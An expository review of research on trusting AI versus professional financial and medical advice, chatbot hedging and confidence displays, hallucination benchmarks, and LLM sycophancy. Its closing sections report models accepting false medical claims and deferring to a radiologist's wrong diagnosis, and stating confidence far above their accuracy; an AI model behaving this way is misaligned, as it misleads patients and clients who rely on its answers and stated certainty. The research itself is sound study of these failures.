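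Among 63 chatbot users in an older and much smaller survey (Yun and Bickmore, 2025), 30 had followed the chatbot's health advice and only 12 had cross-checked it. People were more likely to follow and to cross-check information from search engines and health websites than information from chatbots.

None of these figures measures how often people take a chatbot's advice over a doctor's. Someone who looks up a cold and stays at home and someone who asks about chest pain and decides to wait both count as not following up. Someone who sees a doctor, hears that the pain is muscular and takes the chatbot's advice instead would count as having followed up.

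## Financial advice from AI, experts and peers

A second doctor or a test can often settle within weeks whether a patient's pain comes from shingles. An investor with conflicting advice about a pension may wait twenty years for the result, and even then may not know which advice was better, because returns also depend on luck. A human adviser may also earn commission on the product they recommend, so the client has to judge the adviser's motives as well as their skill.

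### What investors can learn from returns

Suppose two advisers recommend equally risky portfolios. The better adviser's portfolio earns 2 percentage points a year more on average, but the gap between the two varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the yearly gaps are independent and follow a bell curve, the chance that the better adviser is ahead after *n* years is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{2\sqrt{n}}{10}\right)$$

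where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The chance is 58% after one year and 74% after ten. It takes about 68 years to reach 95%. A client who waits ten years and then sides with whoever made more money would pick the worse adviser about one time in four.

People can learn more when results come quickly. In Filiz's *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*, participants forecast over 40 rounds whether a share price would rise or fall. They could use an algorithm that was right 70% of the time, and their own intuitive forecasts were usually much less accurate. With feedback after every round and money at stake, they became better at judging their own ability and less averse to the algorithm. Dietvorst's participants had lost confidence in a model after seeing its errors, but Filiz's also had many chances to notice that their own forecasts were worse.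 An investor who reviews a pension once a year would need 40 years to see as many results.

Clients can check some parts of financial advice immediately, such as fees. Suppose an adviser recommends a fund that charges 1.5% a year, a chatbot recommends a similar fund that charges 0.2%, and both would grow by 5% a year before charges. After twenty years, $100,000 would be worth about $199,000 in the first fund and $255,000 in the second. Even a client who doesn't understand markets can ask what justifies the extra charge and whether the adviser receives any of it.

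### The same advice in three styles

*How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) tested how people respond to the way financial advice is written. The 285 US participants read about people facing decisions such as whether to pay off credit card debt or buy travel insurance, and each rated four pieces of advice on ten seven-point scales.

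The three versions of the advice for each decision had the same facts, figures, main reasoning and recommendation. The AI version was impersonal and analytical. The expert version had a measured, professional tone and appealed to financial principles and long-term plans. The peer version read like a post in an online community, with informal language and personal experience.

The table compares the expert and peer versions with the AI version, in standard deviations (Cohen's d). Differences of 0.15 or less could be due to chance.

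| Rating | Expert compared with AI | Peer compared with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to read | +0.47 | +0.53 |
| Fits the person's situation | +0.39 | +0.15 |
| Gives clear reasoning | +0.30 | +0.17 |
| Easy for a novice to misunderstand | −0.30 | −0.26 |
| High quality overall | +0.27 | +0.02 |
| Could put the person at financial risk | −0.27 | −0.04 |
| Would trust it | +0.24 | +0.05 |
| Would feel comfortable following it | +0.23 | +0.07 |
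| Source seems knowledgeable | +0.20 | −0.19 |
| Acknowledges risks | −0.10 | −0.17 |

The expert version did better on nine of the ten ratings, but the differences were modest. The 0.24 for trust is also about a quarter of a point on the seven-point scale.

Of the participants, 100 saw correct source labels, 92 saw no labels and 93 saw wrong ones. Even without labels, participants rated the expert version above the AI version on eight measures, by as much as 0.60 for how well the advice fitted the person's situation. Correct labels made little further difference. The AI version scored 0.42 higher on both fit and overall quality when it was wrongly labelled as coming from an expert or an online community than when it had no label.

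The participants also ranked all three versions of another piece of advice side by side. *Trustworthy FinAInce*, a companion paper by Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), reports that 47.4% put the expert version first, 29.1% the peer version and 23.5% the AI version. Only 7.0% said the named source had influenced their ranking, though about a third of them had seen no label.

All three versions made the same recommendation, so nobody had to choose between conflicting advice. Participants also said only what they would do, and Maier and colleagues found that higher ratings do not always change how people act.

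### Why the AI text did worse than in medicine and law

In the medical and legal experiments, readers who did not know the author usually preferred the LLM's text. The finance result looks like the opposite, but no financial planner wrote the "expert" advice. Kapadia and colleagues asked GPT-5.3 Instant to answer as a "neutral AI financial assistant", checked its answers, and then wrote expert and peer versions of the same content by hand. The experiment therefore compares three writing styles rather than LLMs with professionals.

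This design removed two advantages that LLMs had in the earlier experiments. People could prefer an LLM's medical answer because it contained more useful information, but here the content was the same. The doctors in Shekar's study also answered briefly, whereas here the researchers wrote the expert advice carefully and kept it about as long as the AI's.

The finance experiment also restricted the AI's style. Its design ruled out personal anecdotes and emotional validation, and the prompt asked for neutrality. The unlabelled AI text did worst at responding to the person's particular situation, which was a strength of ChatGPT's answers in Ruben's medical experiment. An ordinary chatbot, free to sound warm and personal, might have done better.

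The expert version led even without labels, so labels cannot be the main reason for its lead. Unfamiliarity with AI is also an unconvincing explanation, since two-thirds of the participants had already used AI for their personal finances. The result counts against one idea from the legal experiments, that readers mistake complicated language for good advice, because participants found the AI version the hardest to read and did not favor it for that.

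People may still want different things from financial advice than from medical or legal advice. To find out, researchers would need to compare answers by practising financial planners with answers by an LLM with no restrictions on how it writes.

Preferring the way experts write would not protect clients from bad AI advice, because an LLM can write the same way. Kapadia and colleagues warn that polished, professional language can make people trust advice that no qualified person has reviewed.

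### Choosing between a person and an algorithm

Experiments in which people choose who will invest for them show little general aversion to algorithms. In *Algorithm aversion in delegated investing* (Germann and Merkle, 2023), young adults could tie their pay to either a human fund manager or an investment algorithm. They cared about returns but had no strong preference between the two. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) found no difference in trust or investment between a human adviser and a robo-adviser (an automated service that recommends or manages investments), except that the human seemed slightly more dependable.

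Holzmeister, Holmén and colleagues (2020), in *Delegation Decisions in Finance*, also tested whether an adviser's pay matters. They asked 550 members of the Swedish public to make 25 investment decisions. Each person could then replace their own decisions with those of an algorithm or a finance professional. Some professionals earned more when the investments did better, and others received a fixed 200 kronor (about $22).

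People were most likely to delegate their decisions to the algorithm, next most likely to a professional whose pay rose with the returns, and least likely to a professional on fixed pay. Those who delegated were willing to pay about the same for each. People were more likely to delegate if they trusted the adviser more or tended to shift blame onto others, and less likely if they had made better decisions themselves.

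The professional on fixed pay had no financial reason to try hard, but also no reason to push a particular product. A commission creates a different problem, because it can reward the adviser for recommending something worse for the client. The Swedish result shows that clients pay attention to incentives, but it does not show how strongly they would react to a commission.

Automated advice can have conflicts of interest too. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (2025) argues that robo-advisers replace sales commissions with conflicts that come from how digital platforms make money. These conflicts may be harder for clients to notice than a commission, since clients cannot easily see how the system reached its recommendation. A client would need to know whether a chatbot's owner earns money from the products it recommends before treating the chatbot as a neutral check on a commissioned adviser.

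Willingness to follow an algorithm also differs from willingness to pay for it. In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), people initially adopted a human's advice 56% of the time and an algorithm's 57.7%. After an adviser failed on the seventh day of the simulated investing, adoption fell back to about these levels for both. Yet willingness to pay was 79% for the human and 63% for the algorithm.

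According to LeCompte, in *Automation Bias Among Individual Investors*, the 800 respondents to a survey by the legal scholar Nizan Packin preferred algorithmic advisers to human brokers, even after poor performance. The investments were imagined, though, and respondents may be less forgiving with their own savings.

In *Casting out the devil with beelzebub*, Bizer and Filiz (2024) found that when people could lose money, they became less willing to use an algorithm that was better than a human expert. The absence of this risk may help explain the algorithm's popularity in the Swedish experiment, where no participant could end up with less than the 100 kronor they started with.

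### Bank customers and a banker who uses AI

Customers of a German savings bank were more willing to follow advice that involved a person. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) recruited customers visiting two branches in autumn 2021 and analysed the decisions of 130 of them. Each customer was shown ten real personal loans and had €100 for each one. They decided whether to invest, received advice, and then decided again. At least one customer in ten received the actual result of one of their decisions.

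Some customers learned that the advice came from an AI, and others that a banker had produced it with AI's help. On the four loans where both groups received identical advice, customers followed it 68.3% of the time when it came from the AI alone and 79.2% of the time when a banker was involved. Across all ten loans, after adjusting for differences in the advice and the customers, a banker's involvement raised the rate at which customers followed the advice by 15.5 percentage points. The effect was stronger for riskier loans, which fits Bizer and Filiz's finding about losses.

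A third group received the banker's advice with no mention of AI and followed it about as often as the group that knew about both. Yang and colleagues conclude that customers did not value the combination for its accuracy. In an additional online experiment, a human's involvement appeared to make people more comfortable relying on the advice.

The banker did not make the advice more accurate, since both sets of recommendations were right for seven of the ten loans. Customers earned more by following advice more often, but only because the advice was better than their own decisions. A banker's involvement could make people just as willing to follow poor advice. These bankers also had no product to sell, because the researchers paid them for correct recommendations.

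The bankers, in effect, received a second opinion from the AI. They first assessed loans alone, then saw the AI's risk ratings and could revise their recommendations. They moved towards the AI but still disagreed with its recommendation 30% of the time. Their final accuracy was 3 percentage points lower than the AI's, a gap that could easily be due to chance. By the formula for two advisers given earlier, the AI was right in

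$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{0.03}{2 \times 0.30} = 55\%$$

of the disagreements. A customer who saw both recommendations would have had little reason to prefer either.

Investors can increasingly get advice from both professionals and AI. Kapadia and colleagues cite a survey of US adults who had sought financial guidance in the previous year. Of these, 32% had consulted a professional and 18% had used AI tools. Respondents had much more confidence in professionals than in AI. But no investor in the experiments above received conflicting recommendations from a professional and an AI, so the experiments cannot show how people use a chatbot to check their adviser.

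Some of these conflicts may come from misunderstanding. Holzmeister and colleagues found that professionals interpreted the risk levels clients requested so differently that clients who asked for different levels could end up with similar portfolios. If an adviser and a chatbot disagree about what "moderate risk" means, clients can tell both the largest loss they could bear and ask again.

### How far pension savers follow an AI

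A saver can also choose a portfolio between their own plan and the AI's. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to divide an imagined pension balance among eleven products. The participants then saw an AI's recommendation and could change their choices. They earned a bonus based on their portfolio's simulated performance.

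Half the participants saw an aggressive portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo, and the others saw a conservative one from GPT-4o. Both models had received the same product information. The aggressive portfolio put 30% into one very high-risk product, compared with 5% in the conservative portfolio. The aggressive portfolio's expected return was about 3 percentage points a year higher, but its returns varied nearly three times as much. It would probably earn more over several good years, but that would not show that it had been the better advice for a cautious saver.

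About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into people's final portfolios. After seeing the advice, 81% of people changed their portfolios, and almost all of them moved towards the AI's portfolio, typically about halfway. The advice changed how much risk they took but did not detectably improve their expected return for that risk.

The share that carried over was 41% with a short rationale and 32% without one, a difference that could be due to chance.

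Many savers misjudged how their own portfolio compared with the AI's. Asked afterwards, 27% thought their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the recommended one, but this was true of only 3%. The savers who made this mistake did so even though they had a table of each product's past returns and volatility in front of them. They changed their portfolios as much as other people did, but less in the AI's direction.

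The AI's recommendation also depended partly on chance. Choi and colleagues asked each model the same question 100 times and used its most common portfolio, which appeared 32 times for GPT-4 Turbo and only 16 times for GPT-4o. These models are from 2024, and newer ones may be more consistent. But a client whose chatbot disagrees with their adviser can check for this by asking again in a new conversation. If the answer changes, the disagreement is weaker evidence against the adviser's advice.

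### An AI that sometimes gives no advice

An AI could also abstain, or stay silent, when it has little to add. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to abstention. Their 455 participants made eight decisions about matters such as credit cards, retirement and debt. Each decision had two good options and two or three clearly worse ones. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. They never learned which answers were right.

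One group's AI advised on every decision. The other group read that their AI would give recommendations when its input was judged beneficial. Twice in decisions three to six, this AI displayed only "No advice available." The researchers then measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation in the last two decisions, when both groups received advice.

| How participants rated their own financial skill | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
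|---|---|---|
| Highest (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Lower (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Abstention raised acceptance by 15.1 percentage points among people who considered themselves experts. Among the others, acceptance was 5.3 points lower. That drop could be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups' responses was statistically significant. The self-rated experts were only a quarter of the sample, so the two changes almost exactly cancel out. A company that tested abstention on all its users together might conclude that it had no effect.

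The effect of abstention depended on how expert people thought they were, but it was no different for people who chose better options before seeing any advice. The self-rated experts were members of an online panel, so the result may not apply to financial advisers.

Wolczynski and colleagues propose that mental effort explains the difference. People who trust their own judgment have to keep comparing it with the AI's, which is tiring, so they get a rest when the AI occasionally gives no advice. People who doubt their judgment get no such relief, because without advice they have to solve the problem alone. On a five-point scale, self-rated experts reported a mental burden of 2.64 when the AI always advised and 2.14 when it sometimes abstained. The others reported 2.81 in both cases.

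The evidence that this relief caused the higher acceptance is weaker. In the statistical model, reduced effort accounts for only about 2.3 of the 15 percentage points by which acceptance rose. Participants also reported their effort at the end, so those who had found the advice easy to accept may have remembered the task as less tiring.

The AI's abstentions seem to have kept self-rated experts from losing interest in its advice. Among those whose first answer was wrong, acceptance was 57% to 61% in both groups before the abstentions began. Afterwards, acceptance was 67% with the abstaining AI and 41% with the AI that always advised, though the fall in the second group was only marginally significant.

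These people may have been annoyed by what the AI advised, and not only tired of being advised. In place of the two abstentions, the AI that always advised made two recommendations drawn from the good options, whether or not the person needed correcting. It could therefore tell someone who had already chosen well to switch to an option that was no better. Wolczynski and colleagues found no sign that experts who met more disagreement later accepted less advice, but the number of experts was small.

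The researchers chose the abstentions at random, and the AI's advice was always sound. This let them isolate people's reaction to the silence, but the experiment does not test an AI that abstains because it is uncertain. A client could infer from such an AI's silence that the question is hard, and the advice it did give would be more likely to be right, so accepting more of it would be easier to justify. In the experiment, accepting more advice could never move anyone from a good option to a bad one, but a real AI that abstains on some questions can still be wrong on others.

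## Confident tone, disclaimers and stated uncertainty

When an AI abstains, the client has only the professional's advice. Most chatbots answer anyway, but word their answers to show that they might be wrong. The simplest way is a fixed disclaimer, such as "I am an AI and cannot diagnose", which is the same whatever the answer. A vague hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but", casts doubt on one particular answer without showing how much or why. A chatbot can be more specific by giving a calibrated probability that the answer is right, such as 70%, or by naming the reason for doubt, such as that it can't rule out a blood clot without a scan.

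### A warning on every answer

Suppose a chatbot gives a client ten answers, three of them wrong, and the client can't tell which. The table shows how much a warning would help.

| Where the warning appears | Right when there is a warning | Right when there is none |
|---|---|---|
| On all ten answers | 7 of 10 (70%) | No such answers |
| On five answers picked at random | 70% on average | 70% on average |
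| On the four answers most likely to be wrong | 2 of 4 (50%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |

If all ten answers carry a warning, each still has a 70% chance of being right. A client who trusts the chatbot less because of the warnings will reject more of the seven right answers as well as more of the three wrong ones. The warnings in the last row are useful even though they miss one wrong answer and appear on two right ones.

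A warning on every answer can still do some good if it prompts the client to check, because checking may reveal which answers are wrong. But the warning doesn't help the client decide which answers to check first.

### Fifteen chatbot answers about five complaints

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people, mostly from Germany, the UK and Switzerland, to judge 15 short chatbot answers. Three answers addressed each of five complaints: chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child's high fever. An AI tool wrote them to vary in accuracy (ten accurate, five not), tone (eight confident, seven tentative) and disclaimers (seven with, eight without). The researchers classified the answers as accurate or inaccurate themselves, and no clinician checked their classifications.

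Accuracy had by far the clearest effect. On a seven-point scale, people trusted inaccurate advice about two points less than accurate advice. Still, between 11% and 36% of participants believed each inaccurate answer. The most widely believed of these attributed a headache to "probably just eye strain or dehydration".

Tone made little difference. The table averages the published ratings for each type of answer, on the same seven-point scale.

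| Type of answer | Chatbot sounds confident | Would follow the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, confident wording (5 answers) | 5.39 | 5.10 |
| Accurate, tentative wording (5) | 5.33 | 5.16 |
| Inaccurate, confident wording (3) | 4.01 | 2.62 |
| Inaccurate, tentative wording (2) | 4.10 | 3.73 |

Tentatively worded answers sounded about as confident as confidently worded ones, while inaccurate answers sounded less confident whatever their wording. People may partly judge how confident a chatbot sounds by whether they believe it. They were more willing to follow inaccurate advice when it was worded tentatively, but this comparison rests on five answers about different complaints. One confident answer was that heartburn is "never dangerous", which is easier to recognise as wrong than a guess about eye strain.

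The share of people who would seek a second opinion ranged from 50.4% to 88.7% for answers with a disclaimer, and from 40.9% to 88.7% for answers without one. These ranges don't show the effect of a disclaimer, because no two answers about the same complaint differed only in whether they had one. Only one of the seven answers with a disclaimer was inaccurate, compared with four of the eight without. Everyone also saw the answers in the same order, so earlier answers may have affected reactions to later ones.

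The content of the advice probably explains much of the variation. The 88.7% with a disclaimer was for advice to ignore heartburn, which 76.5% of participants thought was inaccurate, and the 50.4% was for accurate advice about a rash. An answer about chest pain told the user to call emergency services immediately, so anyone who followed it would see a doctor with or without the disclaimer.

The 40.9% may also be a mistake. Elsewhere Denecke and Gabarron report that, for answers without a disclaimer, at most 20.9% of people were neutral about a second opinion and at most 15.7% were against it. That leaves at least 63.4% in favour for every such answer.

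### "I'm not sure, but"

An earlier experiment did separate the expression of doubt from the content. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, had 404 people answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine but taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. The AI was right on four questions and wrong on four, and participants could also search the internet.

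In one group, the AI's answers began with a plain "yes" or "no". In two other groups, a randomly chosen half of the answers began with an expression of doubt instead, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems like...").

| | Same answer as the AI | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI never expressed doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI sometimes began "It's not clear, but" | 77.6% | 67.9% |
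| AI sometimes began "I'm not sure, but" | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

The first-person wording significantly reduced agreement and increased the number of correct answers. The smaller changes with the impersonal wording could be due to chance.

The AI expressed doubt at random, so its doubt couldn't show people which answers were wrong. It probably helped by making them more cautious, because they were relying on the AI far too much. When an AI that never expressed doubt was wrong, people were right only 33.0% of the time, compared with 64.7% for people without the AI. In the first-person group, people said they had done their own internet search on 23.0% of questions when the AI expressed no doubt and on 34.1% when it did.

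People in the first-person group also seem to have been more cautious about answers without a hedge. They were right on 75.7% of the questions where the AI expressed doubt and 73.6% of the others. Both figures are well above the 63.9% in the group that never saw any doubt, though they come from separate statistical models.

The benefit of random doubt depends on how often the AI is wrong. An exploratory analysis by Kim and colleagues compared answers with and without doubt within each group. "I'm not sure" lowered people's accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. For "It's not clear", the figures were 11.7 and 15.2 points. With an AI that is right 85% of the time, and people who react in the same way, the overall effects would be

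$$0.15 \times 8.4 - 0.85 \times 3.0 \approx -1.3$$

$$0.15 \times 15.2 - 0.85 \times 11.7 \approx -7.7$$

Random hedging would therefore make people slightly less accurate with the first wording and much less accurate with the second, so a good AI needs to express doubt selectively.

Companies may have a commercial reason to avoid hedges. On average, participants rated their wish to use the system at 2.91 out of 5 when it expressed uncertainty in the first person and 3.25 when it expressed none. One participant found the AI too "non-committal" to trust.

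Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of the time when it began "I am certain it's". The rate was 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's", although many speakers would use these two phrases interchangeably.

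### Percentages and confidence labels

In newer experiments, people consistently respond to an AI's stated confidence, but the results differ on whether this makes them more accurate. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot's right or wrong answer to a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Most versions indicated high or low confidence through a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence.

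Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Answers marked with high confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked with low confidence 3.62, the same averages as for right and wrong answers respectively. The confidence marker therefore affected ratings about as much as the answer's actual accuracy did, and both effects were small. Even with a low-confidence marker, people on average thought the answer more accurate than not. The researchers assigned the markers without regard to which answers were right, so the markers could not have helped participants judge the answers.

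Percentages led to less initial trust than "high" and "low" labels, perhaps because people don't agree on what a percentage means. In interviews with eight people aged 16 to 29, Warren and colleagues found that some read it as the chance that the answer was right, while others read it as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the cited source. One person thought high confidence meant the AI had double-checked its answer, so there was no need to check it again. Someone who reads "85%" as a sign of double-checking will check less than someone who reads it as a 15% chance of error.

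Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested numerical uncertainty with a design similar to Kim's. Their 192 participants answered eight medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which was again right on half of them. Some participants saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, some saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and some saw the uncertain words highlighted.

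None of these displays improved accuracy. Accuracy was 65.7% without any uncertainty information and 61.7% with a single score, a difference that could be due to chance. Highlighting uncertain words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Scores for each step lowered the estimated chance that people would click a link to check the answer from 55.7% to 31.8%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people may have used these scores to judge the answer instead of looking for outside evidence.

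Kim's hedges may have helped more because they led to more checking. In Kim's experiment, people shown answers without hedges reported using their own internet search on about 19% of questions. In the newer experiment, the comparable group did so on about half, so there was less room for improvement. The newer experiment's confidence scores also came from the model itself and may have been high for wrong answers.

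An AI's confidence can make people more confident in their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their decisions on a seven-point scale. Their average rating was about 0.25 points higher when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low, but only 0.14 points higher when the AI's advice was correct than when it was wrong.

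Stated confidence helps people more when it reflects how likely the answer is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), researchers adjusted the wording of LLMs' explanations to match the models' internal confidence, and people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

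To help a client decide which answers to doubt, a chatbot's stated probabilities must differ between answers as well as be calibrated. A chatbot that marks all ten answers in the earlier example "70%" is perfectly calibrated, since seven are right, but this gives the client no more help in choosing between them than a fixed disclaimer. If it marks six answers "90%" and four "40%", and is still calibrated, it will also be right about seven times in ten on average, but the client will know which four answers to doubt.

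Words alone can't convey probabilities precisely. Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025) point out in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* that patients interpret terms such as "rare" and "common" very differently. According to *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, adding numbers to these terms makes interpretations more consistent. It may slightly reduce trust in the numbers without reducing trust in the source.

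Adding numbers can make uncertainty harder to understand. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* describes randomised trials in which people read about the results of a health study. A plain statement of how certain the evidence was overall helped them understand that certainty, although most still misjudged how sure they could be. Adding a margin of error made the evidence seem even less certain and made its overall certainty harder to understand.

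### Naming the source of doubt

A patient who reads that there is a 30% chance of a clot knows how worried to be, but not how to find out whether there is one. If the chatbot adds that a scan would show this, the patient can ask the doctor for one. Many of the free-form answers in Fraile Navarro's triage test similarly named a source of doubt, explaining which home test result would mean going straight to the emergency department.

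*Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* distinguishes between a known gap in knowledge, disagreement among people or sources, and numerical uncertainty such as a margin of error. These need different responses. A test might provide patient information the chatbot lacks, but it won't resolve a disagreement among specialists about what to do about the result.

The wording of a hedge can suggest a reason for the AI's doubt even when it doesn't state one. After reading "It's not clear, but", 51.5% of Kim's participants thought the AI had found conflicting or unreliable information or that the question was inherently hard, compared with 41.3% after "I'm not sure, but". After "I'm not sure, but", 20.7% blamed the AI's limitations, compared with 7.4% after the impersonal wording. The doubt the AI expressed was random, so all these explanations were wrong. A few participants thought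 the AI was trying to avoid liability or seem more human, which would give them little reason to check the answer.

Hedging with a reason may also reduce trust less than hedging without one. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes an experiment in which students read news articles about cancer research. They found scientists who acknowledged the limitations of their own study more trustworthy and no less expert. The reaction to Kim's AI was different, possibly because the scientists explained their doubts, or because readers give people more credit for admitting doubt than they give an AI.

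The closest test with a chatbot is a version in Warren's experiment that combined source icons with a sentence about whether the sources agreed. Participants felt this version gave them more of the information they needed to judge the answer than a prominent "high" or "low" confidence marker did (3.50 versus 3.34 out of 5). But their ratings of the answer's accuracy did not differ significantly between the two.

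Links to sources can mislead as well. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarises experiments in which access to sources may have helped people spot wrong answers, but citations that gave the answer little support also increased trust.

### How well models know when they are wrong

A model's stated probability is only as reliable as its ability to estimate its own errors. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), models answered hard exam questions with ten options each. They were right only 16% to 29% of the time, but their stated confidence was on average 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. It was also 25 to 60 points higher than the probabilities with which they generated their answers, so those probabilities were a less overconfident signal. The degree of overconfidence varied by task. Leading models get far more exam questions right, which leaves less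 room for overconfidence.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that the confidence a model reports is tied more closely to how firmly it holds to its answer than to whether the answer is correct. The researchers asked models, after they had answered, to rate from 0 to 100 how likely the answer was to be correct. If the number mainly reflects commitment, a client who gets "95" learns that the model is unlikely to change its answer, which is much less useful than knowing that the answer has a 95% chance of being right.

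Training can make models report their internal confidence more faithfully. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), models expressed uncertainty almost as faithfully in words (scoring 0.73 to 0.78) as in numbers (0.78 to 0.81). But a model that faithfully reports its confidence can still mislead the client if that confidence is misplaced. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) finds that people rely too much on overconfident models in more than one language.

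### How often models guess

A model can also signal doubt by answering "I don't know". Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests this with factual questions in fields including health, law and business. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions not answered correctly for which the model gave a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or none.

In October 2026, this rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis also reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 that month and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November. So when GPT-6.2 Astra could not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer more often than not, while Gemini 4 Argon rarely did. These rates can change quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor.

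The rate is not the share of all answers that are wrong, because it leaves out the questions a model gets right. The benchmark also reports a net score, which rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones. If *a* is the share of questions a model gets right and *g* is its hallucination rate, the net score is

$$a - g(1 - a)$$

Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48, on a scale that runs up to 100. The following results follow from these scores and the models' hallucination rates, ignoring partial answers.

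| | Right, out of all questions | Right, when it gave an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 79% |

Claude Opus 5.5 answered more questions correctly, but when Gemini 4 Carbon gave an answer, it was more likely to be right. A client who has only the chatbot might prefer the model with more correct answers. If the answer contradicts a professional, the client has more reason to take it seriously when it comes from a model that usually responds "I don't know" instead of guessing.

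However, a low rate of guessing does not show that a model knows much, because a model that refused every question would score 0%. In an earlier version of the results, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

The benchmark also tests recall of facts, but many disagreements with professionals are about judgment. It measures the skill of admitting ignorance of a fact, not the separate skill of giving a sound probability for a diagnosis.

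## What a model should say when a professional disagrees with it

Even a chatbot that estimates its own accuracy well can mislead a client if it changes its answer as soon as the client mentions that a doctor disagrees. In some experiments, models change their answers this way, and in others they side with the client for equally weak reasons.

### False claims with an expert behind them

In *Mapping the susceptibility of large language models to medical misinformation* (2026), Omar, Sorin and colleagues tested how often 20 LLMs accepted false medical claims. The 3.4 million prompts were based on hospital discharge notes, invented clinical cases and social media posts, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center. Some prompts included a poor argument for the claim, for example that most people believe it or that a senior clinician endorses it.

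The models accepted about 32% of the claims when no argument came with them and about 35% when a senior clinician endorsed them. Most of the other bad arguments lowered acceptance or made no difference. An appeal to popularity, for instance, cut it to about 12%.

Three percentage points is a small effect, though. Where the claim appeared mattered far more. Models accepted about 46% of the false claims in discharge notes and 9% of those from social media. Eyal Klang, who co-led the research, says in Khaleej Times' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* that current systems can treat confident medical language as true by default. The content may also explain part of the gap, because many health myths on social media are well known, while a false instruction in a hospital note can be obscure.

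Attributing a wrong diagnosis to a specialist had a much larger effect in a dental experiment. In *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026) gave 200 cases to five models, including ChatGPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model received each case in three separate conversations: once with no hint, once with a sentence linking the finding to a wrong diagnosis, and once with a statement that a radiologist had made that same wrong diagnosis.

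The models were right in 53.5% to 65.0% of cases without a hint, but in 28.5% to 44.0% when the radiologist had named the wrong diagnosis. The odds of a sycophantic answer were 2.92 times as high when the hint carried the radiologist's name as when it was anonymous, which would raise a rate of 20% to 42%. When the prompt included the radiologist's opinion, the models' stated confidence did not differ clearly between right and wrong answers.

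These models may have deferred more than Omar's because their initial answers were often wrong and the suggested diagnoses were all plausible. Geduk and colleagues also left the models' reasoning modes off, and a model that works through the case before answering might defer less.

Giving weight to a specialist is not a mistake in itself. The radiologist in this experiment was always wrong, so the experiment could measure only the harm from deferring. Take a model that is right 60% of the time alone and 36% of the time when a specialist names a wrong diagnosis. Suppose it would be right 90% of the time when the specialist names the correct one. If the specialist is right in a share *s* of cases, the model's accuracy is

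$$0.90\,s + 0.36\,(1 - s)$$

This is higher than 60% whenever *s* is above about 44%. A good radiologist is well above that, so a model that defers could be more accurate overall than one that ignores specialists.

But a deferential model is a poor check on the doctor. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time. An independent model agrees with the doctor in 70% of the cases where the doctor is right and 10% of those where the doctor is wrong. When it agrees, the chance that the doctor is right rises to 97%. A deferential model agrees in 90% of the cases where the doctor is right and 50% of those where the doctor is wrong, so its agreement raises the chance only to 88%. Clients can partly avoid this problem by describing their symptoms and asking for the chatbot's opinion before they mention the doctor's.

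### Whether models favour people or algorithms

Other tests found models favouring algorithms over experts. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) first asked eight models from mid-2024 to rate from 1 to 100 how much they would trust an expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, such as diagnosing a disease. Every model rated the experts higher on average, by 5 to 31 points.

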